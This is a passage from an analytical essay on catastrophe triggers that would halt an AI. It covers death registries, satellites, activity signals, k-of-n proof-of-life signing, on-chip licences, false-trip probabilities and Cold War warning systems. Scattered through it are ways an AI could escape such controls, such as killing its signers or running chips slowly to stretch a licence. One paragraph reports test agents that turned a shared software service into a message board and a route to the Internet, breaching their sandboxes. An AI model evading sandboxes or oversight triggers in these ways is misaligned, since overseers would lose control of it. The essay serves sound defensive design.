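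An empty city is also hard to interpret. Middle East Eye (2025) reported that the lab saw no large movement of people out of El Fasher in the first week, which raised the fear that most civilians were trapped or dead. A year later, allAfrica's *Yale Report Reveals El Fasher's Devastation a Year After RSF Takeover* (2026) described activity confined to about five square kilometres and no sign of life in eight of nine major markets. Vegetation in the city was about 9 per cent above its pre-war average because fewer people, animals and vehicles were there to keep it down.

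Many of the missing residents had fled, however. The Rio Times' *Fewer Than 70,000 Remain in El Fasher, Sudan* (2026) cites a WHO figure of more than 700,000 displaced people in Tawila, 40 kilometres away, though some may have come from places other than El Fasher. Savage Minds' *El Fasher One Year Later* reports the lab's estimate that 70,000 people were unaccounted for, meaning they appeared in neither the images nor aid agencies' records. The lab produced that estimate a year after the killings, and it depended on aid workers being alive to keep the records.

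### Lights, power, phones and vibrations

Signals from everyday activity arrive much sooner than death records, and machines can read them without an analyst. But activity can stop for many reasons other than death.

Weather satellites photograph the lights of nearly every inhabited place each night, and processed images are usually available within a day or so unless clouds block the view. A dark city has usually lost its electricity. Hurricane Maria and another hurricane earlier that month badly damaged Puerto Rico's power grid and communication networks. According to *Many old people taking care of old people*, a study of older residents, the overall recovery took up to six months, and much longer in some rural communities. Parts of the island were therefore dark for months, although about 99.9 per cent of its people had survived.

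Grid operators measure electricity demand continuously, so a trigger using their data would detect a collapse in load within seconds. On 28 April 2025, a blackout cut off most of Spain and Portugal, where about 60 million people live. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) describes how engineers in Spain had connected 11 more transmission lines to calm unstable swings on the grid, which reduced the swings but worsened the excess voltage that was a root cause of the blackout. A trigger that treated a sudden loss of load as mass death would have halted the AI because of a technical fault.

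Phone and internet companies can measure a fall in traffic within minutes. Coverage is good in cities but poor where few people are online. Damaged cables, software errors and power cuts also reduce traffic, and some governments switch off the internet during protests or school examinations. Total traffic shows little about any particular person, so silence from known individuals is a separate kind of evidence.

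Seismometers, which record earthquakes, also pick up vibrations from traffic, trains and factories almost as soon as they occur. *Global quieting of high-frequency seismic noise due to COVID-19 pandemic lockdown measures* (Lecocq, Hicks and colleagues, 2020) combined records from around the world and reports that this human-made noise fell by up to 50 per cent for months during the 2020 lockdowns. The fall was largest at surface stations in populated areas and closely followed independent measurements of people's movements.

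Almost all the people who had stopped making this noise were alive and at home. One version of the paper's abstract describes seismology as a real-time measure of "population dynamics", while the version published in *Science* has "human activities". The published wording is more accurate, because a seismometer cannot distinguish a commuter who has died from one who is working at home.

Smaller falls in seismic noise happen every week. *The Virgo O3 run and the impact of the environment* (2022) reports that noise at Virgo, a gravitational-wave detector near Pisa in Italy that is very sensitive to vibration, rises during working hours, dips a little at lunchtime and is lowest at weekends and on holidays, with marked drops on Christmas Day 2019 and New Year's Day 2020. The operator could program weekends and holidays into the trigger, but not the COVID-19 lockdowns, whose dates were not known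 in advance. A lockdown can also coincide with a holiday. *COVID-19 societal response captured by seismic noise in China and Italy* (2020) compares Chinese records from 2018 and 2020 by lining them up on the Lunar New Year. In 2020 the holiday began two days after Wuhan went into lockdown, so for the first few days an observer with only a seismometer could not easily have separated the effects of the two.

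Activity signals have another weakness under the operator's rule, because a million people are only about 0.3 per cent of the population of the United States and 0.07 per cent of India's. If electricity use fell in the same proportion, the drop would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary effects of weather and weekends. These signals could detect a million deaths only if most of them happened in one place, such as a destroyed city, and even then an evacuation would produce much the same signal.

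### Activity without people

A trigger could also miss a real mass death, because much of what these sensors detect continues without anyone present. Street lamps on timers or light sensors come on at dusk whether or not anyone is there. Phones stay connected until their batteries run down. Servers keep making backups, installing updates and exchanging automated messages, and data centres have generators for when the grid fails.

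How long infrastructure would keep running after a mass death depends on the system. A conventional grid without staff would probably begin to fail within hours or days, because people have to balance supply and demand and deal with faults. A solar-powered street lamp might work for years. If everyone in a city died overnight, traffic noise would fall by morning, but the lights could look almost normal the following evening.

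Automation by AI would make the problem worse. In Critch and Tsimerman's solar-panel famine, for example, the robots could push electricity demand up as the population fell, and driverless lorries would shake the ground much as lorries with drivers do. No one would need to forge the readings. An operator who sets the trigger to fire when activity drops assumes that people cause most of that activity, which becomes less true as the AI takes over more of the economy.

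### When the sensors fail too

A large disaster can destroy the instruments, their power supply or the links that carry their readings. A missing reading may therefore mean that people have died, that the power is out, that the instrument is broken, or more than one of these. TRT World reported that communications in El Fasher were severely disrupted during the killings, so phone traffic could not have shown whether people had died or only lost their connection.

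A disaster that closes death registry offices can make the recorded number of deaths fall. Suppose a country of about 90 million people has 1,000 registry offices, each of which records two deaths a day. A disaster kills 2.7 million people in the districts of 300 offices and closes those offices. The other 700 keep recording deaths as usual, so the national total drops from 2,000 a day to 1,400. A program that treats a missing report as zero would wrongly register a drop in deaths. The same error can occur on a smaller scale if the offices stay open but fall behind, as they did in Puerto Rico.

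The operator can have every instrument send a regular status message along with its measurements, which helps distinguish quiet conditions from a failed instrument. A seismometer with its own battery and satellite link can then report that it is working and that the ground is quiet. For registries, the program should count how many offices have reported and refuse to calculate a total if too many are missing. Neither measure identifies why reports are missing, so the operator still has to decide beforehand whether the AI should keep running if, for example, 300 offices do not report.

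Satellites are safer because a disaster on the ground does not damage them, but they still need ground stations to receive their images and, for now, people to check those images. Smoke or cloud can also hide a city for days. Adding different kinds of sensor helps only to the extent that one event cannot disable or mislead them all.

### Applying the million-death rule

The table assumes that a million people in one country die within a week, which gives the sensors more than three weeks to register the deaths before a 30-day limit expires. If the deaths were spread over the whole month, the slower signals would do worse.

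| Signal | Usual delay | Innocent explanations | Could it fire correctly within 30 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death registration | Days to weeks in the best systems; a year or more, or no data, elsewhere | Backlogs, late reports entered together | Yes, where registration is fast and most offices survive |
| Excess-death estimate | Weeks with weekly monitoring; more than a year for the WHO's global study | A wrong baseline, migration, changes in reporting | Only where registration is fast |
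| Satellite images of bodies | One to three days if analysts know where to look | Debris, belongings, people lying down | Unlikely; images can reveal killing but cannot count a million dead |
| Satellite images of graves | Weeks to months | A new cemetery, burials moved from elsewhere | Very unlikely |
| Night-time light | About a day, longer under cloud | Power cuts, curfews, evacuation | Only as a sign that a whole city has gone dark |
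| Electricity load | Seconds | Grid faults, holidays, mild weather | It could fire at once, but a blackout would fire it too |
| Phone and internet traffic | Minutes | Cut cables, software faults, government shutdowns | It could fire at once, but an outage would fire it too |
| Human-made seismic noise | Minutes to hours | Weekends, holidays, strikes, lockdowns | Only if the deaths are concentrated near the instruments, and a lockdown could fire it too |

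## Triggers that fire when people stop responding

An operator who cannot count deaths can use a proof-of-life signal as the only trigger, so that the AI halts when a chosen group of people stops confirming that it may keep running. This system needs no death registers or satellites, and it does not have to distinguish 300 destroyed registry offices from 300 that have lost power, because it stops after any long silence.

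Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's "All-OK" signal works on this principle, but they did not specify a protocol. Standard cryptography can supply one.

### One renewal cycle

Suppose the operator appoints nine signers in different countries and requires signatures from any five of them each day. Each signer has a private key, which is a secret number stored on a small device. The controller that can halt the AI holds the nine matching public keys, which can check signatures but cannot produce them. One renewal then works as follows:

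1. Each morning the controller generates a new random number, the challenge, and sends it to all nine signers.
2. Each signer who is able and willing to respond signs the challenge with the private key and returns the signature.
3. The controller checks the signatures against the public keys and the current challenge, and counts each signer only once.
4. The previous permission expires at noon. If at least five valid signatures have arrived by then, the controller issues a new permission that lasts until noon the next day.
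5. If fewer than five have arrived, a grace period of one day begins. The AI keeps running, the controller alerts the operator's staff, and the signers receive a fresh challenge the next morning.
6. If that renewal also fails, the controller shuts the AI down at noon.

The challenge has to be new each time. Otherwise, anyone who had recorded five signatures could resend them every day after the signers had died. A new challenge also prevents signers from preparing two weeks of signatures before a holiday, which improves security but makes missed days more likely. The controller needs a clock that the AI cannot change, because turning it back would extend the permission.

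If all nine signers died just after noon on Monday, their last permission would expire on Tuesday and the grace period would end on Wednesday. The AI could therefore run for 48 hours without them.

### Operating licences for AI chips

A separate controller cannot stop a copy of the model in another data centre. A check inside the chips would be harder to escape, since the model needs advanced chips wherever it runs.

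*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposes "operating licenses" for the specialised chips in AI data centres. A security module on each chip would stop it from working without an up-to-date licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The proposal was mainly meant for export controls. If someone smuggled chips into a forbidden country, the regulator could stop renewing their licences. Licences could also depend on other conditions. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the report, suggested in Knight's *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (2024) that developers might have to pass a safety evaluation before deploying a model. A regulator could likewise require five of nine signatures for each renewal.

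*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a more detailed design, in which every chip contains thousands of small "security blocks" that each act as a dead man's switch. Petrie chose a dead man's switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in unknown places, behind shielding and without an internet connection.

When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner passes it to the authoriser, who signs a licence that is valid only for that number. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Each operation uses one unit, and when the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data.

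Because the allowance starts from zero, an AI that restarted after a power cut would need new licences before it could compute anything. However, he describes an allowance of operations, not hours, so an AI might stretch its last licence tenfold by running its chips at a tenth of their usual speed. A regulator who wanted a firm deadline would have to add a trusted clock.

Petrie relies on the large number of blocks to resist tampering, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. He estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100, an AI chip with 80 billion transistors.

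He also recommends that several independent parties must cooperate to sign a licence, which is k-of-n voting among people. His advice on lost keys is harder to reconcile with a catastrophe trigger. Losing every signing key would disable the chips permanently, so he suggests keeping encrypted backups in several places. Survivors of a disaster might need those backups to restart useful systems. But anyone who could unlock them could also renew the licences after the original signers had died, so the chips might keep running even if the nine stopped responding.

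As of 2026, this hardware appears to exist only as designs and components. Some components are common. CNAS points out that iPhones already use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorised apps and that some commercial products use hardware licences. But manufacturers do not usually design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the chip. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to secure them adequately.

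The 2025 literature still describes plans. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, call their broader scheme, in which a processor on the chip makes verifiable claims about its use, a "proposed technology". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against tampering, possibly by states, among the open problems. Petrie's security blocks are also only a design, with no results from a manufactured chip. Even with a finished product, older chips would run without licences until their owners replaced them, although CNAS suggests that firmware updates could add a weaker form of licence sooner.

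### How often the signers would fail by accident

Signers fall ill, take long flights and lose their devices. If too many of them miss the same renewal, the permission expires even though nobody has died. If this false lapse shuts the AI down, it is a false trip.

Let n be the number of signers, k the number of signatures required, and q the chance that any one signer misses a renewal. The renewal fails if at least n − k + 1 people miss it. If they miss renewals independently of one another, the chance of a false lapse is

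P = Σ C(n, j) × qʲ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = n − k + 1 to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n.

In the operator's system, n is 9 and k is 5, so a false lapse requires at least five absences. Suppose each signer misses one day in ten. The chance of exactly five absences is 126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, or about 0.00083. Six or more absences add about 0.00006, for a total of about 0.0009 per renewal. With daily renewals, a false lapse would occur about once every three years, and the chance of at least one in a given year would be 28 per cent.

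The result depends heavily on how many signatures the operator requires:

| Signatures required from nine signers | Chance of a false lapse per renewal | Average time between false lapses | Number of deaths that makes renewal impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.000003 | About 900 years | 7 |
| 4 | 0.00006 | About 43 years | 6 |
| 5 | 0.0009 | About 3 years | 5 |
| 6 | 0.008 | About 4 months | 4 |
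| 7 | 0.05 | About 19 days | 3 |

Requiring only three signatures would almost eliminate accidental lapses, but three survivors, or a thief with three keys, could then keep the AI running. The system is also slightly more sensitive than the last column shows. If four of the nine signers died under the five-signature rule, the other five could renew the permission only on days when all of them responded, so each renewal would have a 41 per cent chance of failing.

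The table's figures are for an AI that halts after one failed renewal. With the one-day grace period, it halts only after two failures in a row. If failures on different days were independent, the chance that two given consecutive renewals both failed would be 0.00089², or about 0.0000008, and the average wait for a false shutdown would rise from three years to more than 3,000 years.

That figure is far too optimistic. A signer who has influenza today will probably still have it tomorrow. More seriously, all nine signers may depend on the same network, signing software or company's servers, and a fault in any of these could stop them all from responding at once. The binomial formula doesn't account for such common-cause failures.

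Suppose a network outage cuts off all nine signers once every three years on average, and one in ten of these outages outlasts the grace period. Outages alone would then shut the AI down by mistake about once in 30 years, over a hundred times the rate calculated by assuming that signers stop responding independently. Appointing 99 signers instead of nine would not help if they all used the same network.

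Separate networks and a longer grace period would both help. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. But a longer grace period also gives an AI that has killed its overseers more time without supervision.

### What five signatures prove

A successful renewal proves only that someone or something used five of the nine private keys after the controller issued the challenge. Someone might have stolen the keys or threatened their holders. A willing signer might also be badly informed. For example, a signer in a shelter without news could approve the AI every morning while it was killing people outside.

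Five signatures also don't show that billions of other people are alive. Suppose all nine signers live in a country of 50 million people, and a disaster kills a million of them, or 2 per cent, at random. The chance that at least five signers are among the dead is less than one in two million, so the renewals would almost certainly continue through a catastrophe that met the operator's million-death condition. If deaths were random, half the population would have to die before there was an even chance of losing at least five signers.

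A trigger that monitors a small group is therefore much better at detecting the death of that group than at detecting mass death. A much larger group could serve as a sample of the population. If 10,000 randomly chosen residents each missed one day in ten, about 1,000 would be silent on an ordinary day. As long as absences were independent, the number would usually stay within about 60 of that. A disaster that killed 2 per cent of the population would silence about 180 more people, which a program could easily detect. But a public holiday that raised the share of missed days from 10 to 12 per cent would look much the same.

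Silence can also be deliberate. If five signers withhold their signatures because they no longer trust the AI, the permission expires and the AI halts. This halt is not a mistake, because the signers have used the mechanism as a slow kill switch.

### The dead man's pedal at Waterfall

A signal can continue after the person sending it collapses. On 31 January 2003, a passenger train from Sydney to Port Kembla left Waterfall station, kept accelerating at full power and overturned on a curve at about 117 km/h. The driver and six of the 47 passengers died. A special commission found that the driver had gone into cardiac arrest and that the weight of his legs had held down the dead man's pedal, according to the Research Data Australia catalogue.

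The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, the report of a separate safety investigation, explains how this could happen. To keep the train moving, a driver had to hold a foot pedal in its central position or keep a handle twisted. If the driver was not holding the handle, pressing the pedal too hard or too lightly applied the emergency brakes. The investigators asked police volunteers of the driver's height and weight, about 118 kg, to act as if they were unconscious in a simulator. The tests showed that if a person over 110 kg had both feet forward, the weight of their legs alone could hold the pedal in place.

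When investigators tested the train's pedal and handle after the accident, both worked correctly. The pedal measured pressure, which an unconscious driver's legs can supply.

The railway had known about the problem for years. An instructor reported in November 1988 that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal. In March 1991 the manufacturer conceded that this was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kg. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had made the system safer before the accident.

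Some healthy drivers also bypassed the pedal by wedging a flag stick between it and the desk. The investigators examined 29 randomly chosen carriages and found matching wear marks in every one, although maintenance workers may have made some of the marks.

Signers could do something similar. A signer tired of daily requests might write a short program to sign every challenge automatically. The program would keep signing after its owner's death, and a random challenge would not expose it, because the program would sign each day's new number.

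Railways have partly dealt with the problem through vigilance controls, which apply the brakes unless the driver performs or acknowledges a task within a set time. A study for the commission concluded that such a control would have prevented the Waterfall accident. But the investigators warned that a train could become dangerous in less time than the shortest vigilance cycle.

For signers, the equivalent might be a short video call with another signer before each renewal. This would make renewals harder to automate, but signers would miss more days. If each signer's chance of missing a renewal rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the chance of a false lapse would rise from 0.0009 to about 0.02, or about one false lapse every seven weeks. An operator who demands better evidence of life therefore needs more signers, a longer grace period or a lower threshold.

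### Radio 4 and British submarines

If the commander of a British missile submarine loses contact with the government, he or she reportedly checks for an ordinary radio programme. Asking what has happened is dangerous because a radio transmission could reveal the submarine's position to an enemy (Arms Control Wonk, 2007, a blog on nuclear policy). Bevins (1996), in *World ends when you can't hear Naughtie*, reported a claim by the historian Peter Hennessy that the commander's final check is to tune in to *Today*, the morning news programme on BBC Radio 4. If the programme is missing for a secret number of days, the commander opens sealed orders from the prime minister.

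The evidence for this is weak. Bevins's article cites no official document. According to Nautilus Institute's *United Kingdom*, the government kept all its nuclear command arrangements secret until 2008, when it released some procedures for a BBC programme. Forces News describes radio silence as one of several checks. Hackaday's *Radio Apocalypse* (2023) calls the story "probably not true", but it relies on a video by a radio enthusiast, who is unlikely to have seen the orders either.

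Even if the story is false, the check it describes is quite sensible. Waiting several days provides a grace period, and a live news programme is better evidence of life than recorded music, which a computer could keep playing after everyone had died. But a strike or a broken transmitter could also silence the programme, and it does not air on Sundays. Silence would not trigger a launch automatically. Hennessy told Bevins that the commander would still have to decide whether to launch the missiles or sail to New Zealand.

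### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, required both a lack of response from people and physical evidence of an attack. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) describes the system, largely from interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build it.

In Thompson's account, a senior official had to switch Perimeter on during a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected them, it checked its communication links to the General Staff, the top military command. If the links worked and no more signs of attack appeared for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut down, because working links suggested that people who could order a counterattack were still alive. If the links had failed, it gave a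 crew in a protected bunker the authority to launch. The crew could then fire command missiles, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving nuclear weapons.

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes a November 1984 exercise that tested part of this chain. The General Staff activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a communications rocket. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to a long-range missile, which took off for a test area in Kamchatka. The exercise is good evidence that the relay worked, but much weaker evidence that the sensors could have started the process on their own, since the General Staff began the exercise itself.

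People who worked on the system disagree about how automatic it was. Blair, who interviewed Russians who had designed and operated it, wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that machines did the rest. Yarynich described a crew with more discretion. He stressed to Thompson that the crew "can" launch, and said the high command had rejected earlier designs that had no human involvement. Thompson doubted that a soldier alone in a bunker, with a checklist and every sign that the country had just been destroyed, would refuse to launch. Yarynich said he did not know what he would do himself.

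The contradictions are sharper in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon. Viktor Surikov, who had spent over 30 years working on missiles, said that he and his staff had designed sensors to launch the command missiles if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. According to Surikov, the military chief Sergei Akhromeev rejected the design on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and the trigger "was never realized". But the study's collection of testimony, *Interviews and Discussions with Cold-War Era Planners and Analysts*, includes an interview from nine months earlier in which Korobushin himself said that the automatic system was in place and that nobody would need to push a button. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set the system off, Korobushin replied that it was not on and would be activated only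 in a crisis.

Witnesses disagree about whether the Soviet Union deployed an automatic trigger. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report that General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets had considered automatic systems too dangerous and unreliable and had stopped developing them. Several other interviewees said the automatic trigger had been deployed. The Surikov and Korobushin records are summaries from notes, not transcripts, and witnesses may have used the name "Dead Hand" for different designs. The evidence for command missiles and a version with a crew is fairly strong, but it remains uncertain whether the Soviet Union ever fielded a version that could launch without a crew.

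An operator could copy Perimeter by halting the AI only if the signers stopped responding and independent sensors also showed signs of a disaster. A network outage alone would then not cause a shutdown. But Perimeter was designed to detect nuclear explosions, which shake the ground and release radiation. An AI that quietly poisoned its nine overseers might not set off any sensors, and the sensor requirement would then keep it running.

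The amount of evidence a trigger should require depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A false launch by Perimeter could have killed hundreds of millions of people, so silence alone could never have justified a launch. For an AI, silence alone may justify a pause that staff can reverse, but not erasing the model.

According to Yarynich, Perimeter was also meant to give leaders time. If radar showed a possible attack, they could switch the system on and wait for confirmation instead of launching at once, because they knew that retaliation would still be possible after their deaths. A proof-of-life rule could similarly let an AI's overseers spend longer investigating an ambiguous warning, because they would know that killing them would not leave the AI running indefinitely. The rule would not limit the harm the AI could do while they investigated.

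## False alarms, missed catastrophes and voting between sensors

A blackout or a public holiday can trigger a sensor meant to detect mass death, and a network fault can cut off signals from people who are unharmed. The number of false alarms to expect for each correct shutdown depends mainly on how rare the catastrophe is.

### Why false trips dominate

Three assumed round numbers are enough to illustrate the problem. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real catastrophe trigger.

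- A catastrophe that meets the trigger condition happens once every 1,000 years on average.
- A sensor detects 99 per cent of such catastrophes.
- Each sensor raises a false alarm once every ten years on average.

Over 1,000 years, a trigger with one sensor would fire correctly about once (0.99 times) and falsely 100 times. When it fires, the chance that a catastrophe has happened is therefore 0.99 ÷ 100.99, or about 1 per cent.

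This is consistent with the 99 per cent detection rate, which is the chance of an alarm given a catastrophe. Someone who has just received an alarm needs to know the chance of a catastrophe given the alarm, and that also depends on how many ordinary days the sensor can go wrong on. Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would barely change it. For an alarm to be as likely true as false, the sensor would have to raise only about one false alarm every 1,000 years. Demonstrating this with reasonable confidence would take about 100 identical sensors running for 30 years without a false alarm.

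A trigger that is usually wrong may still be worth having. If it trips falsely 101 times for each correct trip, it is worth having when a correct halt prevents more than 101 times the harm that a false trip causes. Pausing for an hour might well meet this condition, since a halt during a real catastrophe could save thousands of lives, but erasing a model that hospitals depend on might not.

### Voting in industrial safety systems

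Chemical plants face the same two errors. A faulty pressure sensor can shut down a refinery unit for no reason or fail to respond while a vessel bursts. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries. IEC 61508 includes methods for calculating how likely a group of sensors is to fail when needed. IEC 61511 also requires designers to specify how many needless shutdowns are acceptable.

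Engineers often install three sensors and use k-of-n voting, which shuts the plant down when at least k of the n sensors alarm. A 1-of-3 rule misses very little, but any sensor's false alarm causes a false trip. A 3-of-3 rule almost never trips falsely, but one dead sensor blocks the shutdown. The 2-of-3 rule is a common compromise because it tolerates one sensor that alarms falsely and one that fails to alarm.

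The false-trip rate under 2-of-3 depends on how often two false alarms overlap. Let λ be each sensor's rate of false alarms, here 0.1 a year, and let d be how long an alarm lasts, here one day or 1/365 of a year. If the sensors fail independently, the calculation is as follows:

1. At a random moment, the chance that sensor B is in false alarm is λd, or about 0.00027.
2. Sensor A starts a false alarm λ times a year, so it does so during one of B's false alarms λ × λd = λ²d times a year.
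3. B can also start during one of A's alarms, so the pair produces 2λ²d overlaps a year.
4. Three sensors form three pairs, so the total is 6λ²d.

With these numbers, the false-trip rate is 6 × 0.1² × 1/365, or about 0.00016 a year, which is one every 6,100 years. The rule detects a catastrophe if at least two sensors respond, which has a probability of 0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01, or 99.97 per cent. Correct trips therefore occur about 0.001 times a year and make up 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.00016), or about 86 per cent, of all trips. The same reasoning gives false-trip rates of 3λ for the 1-of-3 rule and 3λ³d² for the 3-of-3 rule.

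| Rule | Average time between false trips | Catastrophes missed | Share of trips that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10 years | 1% | 1% |
| 1-of-3 | 3.3 years | 0.0001% | 0.3% |
| 2-of-3 | 6,100 years | 0.03% | 86% |
| 3-of-3 | 44 million years | 3% | Almost 100% |

Compared with a single sensor, 2-of-3 voting cuts false trips by a factor of about 600 and missed catastrophes by a factor of about 30. But the calculation assumes that alarms last one day and that the alarms in a real catastrophe overlap. Electricity load can collapse within seconds of a disaster, while a death register may take weeks to show the deaths. To make those two alarms overlap, the operator would have to keep the first one active for perhaps 30 days. With 30-day alarms, the formula gives one false trip every 200 years instead of one every 6,100, and the share of trips caused by a real catastrophe falls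 from 86 to 17 per cent. Three sensors with similar delays would avoid much of this loss.

The detection rate depends on how often technicians test the sensors. Suppose each sensor breaks once every 50 years, with no outward sign, and technicians test it every year. A break then goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the sensor is broken about 1 per cent of the time, which gives the assumed 99 per cent detection rate. If technicians tested only once a decade, each sensor would be broken roughly 10 per cent of the time, and a 2-of-3 system would miss nearly 3 per cent of catastrophes even if the breaks were independent. A refinery can test a pressure sensor by raising the pressure on it, but the operator of a catastrophe trigger can only feed in simulated deaths. This tests the equipment but not the assumption that a real catastrophe would look like the simulation.

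The operator also has to decide how to count a sensor that is known to have failed. If the missing reading counts as an alarm, the two remaining sensors become a 1-of-2 system, with about a 1.7 per cent chance of a false trip during a one-month repair. If it counts as normal, both remaining sensors must respond, and the chance of missing a catastrophe rises to about 2 per cent. Many industrial systems treat a lost signal as a vote to shut down. That choice suits a catastrophe trigger that causes a pause, because a disaster may well destroy the sensors.

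### When sensors fail together

The 86 per cent figure holds only if the sensors' false alarms are independent. Voting does not protect against a common-cause failure, because the sensors then all give the same wrong reading.

Suppose 5 per cent of each sensor's false alarms come from events that set off all three. These events cause 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 false trips a year, or one every 200 years. Chance overlaps among the other 95 per cent of alarms add about 0.00015 a year. The total is about 0.00515 false trips a year against 0.001 correct ones, so only about 16 per cent of trips are correct.

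Stricter voting would not help, because a 3-of-3 rule would also trip on every shared false alarm. The share of true trips would stay at about 16 per cent, and the rule would still miss 3 per cent of catastrophes. Nine sensors would do no better than three if the same events affected all nine.

Engineers call the fraction of failures that sensors share the beta factor. An annex to IEC 61508 has a scoring method that gives sensors a beta factor between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on how well they are separated and how much they differ in type. The method covers hardware faults that stop a safety system from working, so applying the same range to false alarms is only an analogy. The next table shows the share of true trips under 2-of-3 voting for several beta factors and assumed catastrophe rates.

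| Average time between catastrophes | No shared false alarms | 1% shared | 5% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 98% | 90% | 66% | 50% |
| 1,000 years | 86% | 46% | 16% | 9% |
| 10,000 years | 38% | 8% | 2% | 1% |

Two people who agree fully about the equipment can therefore disagree about whether to trust an alarm. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe about once a century would give an alarm from the 5 per cent system a two in three chance of being real, while someone who expects one every 10,000 years would consider nearly every alarm false. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to show which estimate is better.

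Sensors that measure everyday activity probably share more than 10 per cent of their false alarms. A blackout darkens a city, stops its trains and cuts its phone traffic, so it could set off all three sensors in a trigger that relied on lights, vibrations and phones. If half of all false alarms were shared, only about 2 per cent of trips would be caused by a real catastrophe. The operator would do better to combine one of these signals with evidence that does not depend on the power grid, such as satellite images of bodies, even though the images are slower.

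The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows how easily supposedly separate parts can share a weakness. OpenAI ran its test agents in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers meant to keep each agent off the Internet and mostly apart from the other agents. But many of the sandboxes installed software through the same service, Artifactory, with the same login, so a flaw in that service undermined their isolation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents turned Artifactory into a message board and a route to the Internet, and then told one another how to use it.

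OpenAI has since tried to make its defences less dependent on one another. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the company introduced blocking controls at two independent levels after another agent reached the Internet in September, and either level should be enough to prevent such access. This is a 1-of-2 voting rule for blocking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a similar combination of alignment training, sandboxes, blocking and monitoring as "defense in depth". Such layers multiply protection only to the extent that one flaw cannot defeat several of them.

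Common causes also make the system miss catastrophes. If a disaster had a 10 per cent chance of destroying all three sensors before they could raise an alarm, the system would miss at least 10 per cent of catastrophes under any of the three rules. The operator could prevent this by treating the loss of all three sensors as an alarm, but a network outage would then halt the AI.

### Four false warnings

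Missile warning systems have the longest record of the same problem, because the attacks they are built to detect almost never happen. Four well-known false warnings had quite different causes.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Training exercise data, usually described as a training tape, had entered the live warning computers. The same false attack appeared at other US command centres, so the agreement between their screens was not independent evidence of an attack. Fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post took off, although the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, learned that none had detected a launch, and called off the alert after about six minutes. The US Air Force later built a separate facility for tests.

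A faulty computer chip caused the next major alarm, on 3 June 1980. NORAD continually tested its lines to other command centres by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and screens showed attacks by 2, 220 or 2,200 missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers doubted the warning because the numbers kept changing, different command centres showed different figures, and the sensors had detected nothing. The fault recurred three days later, and engineers then traced it to the chip.

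Adding more radars and satellites would not have prevented the 1980 alarm, because the error arose after the sensor data had been collected. A 2-of-3 catastrophe trigger has the same weakness if its three sensors feed one computer, because an error in that computer can turn a correct vote into a false order to halt.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. The alarm was false, caused by sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which looked like the flames of rocket engines. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was false, although he could not be certain. He later explained that a real first strike would probably involve far more than five missiles and that he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars had not confirmed an attack, but missiles so early in their flight would still have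 been beyond the radars' range. A rule that required both satellites and radars to detect an attack would have stopped this alarm automatically, but it would also have delayed the response to a real attack until the missiles were much closer.

Hawaii's false missile alert on 13 January 2018 began with an unannounced drill, not a faulty sensor. A supervisor at the state's emergency agency played a recorded message that contained both "exercise" and "this is not a drill". An employee who believed the attack was real sent a warning to phones, radio and television across the state. The software asked him to confirm his choice but did not require a second person's approval. US military officials soon told the agency that there was no missile, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones, partly because it had not prepared one and partly because staff were unsure whether they needed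 federal approval. It then began requiring two people to approve an alert.

An automatic trigger wired directly to the warning screens could have acted in any of the first three cases before people found the mistake. Officers stopped the response by checking evidence that had not passed through the faulty part or, in Petrov's case, by judging the warning implausible. However, the historical record contains only false alarms that somebody caught or that did little harm. These four cases also don't measure how often a reviewer would dismiss a real attack.

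### Pausing unless someone rules the alarm false

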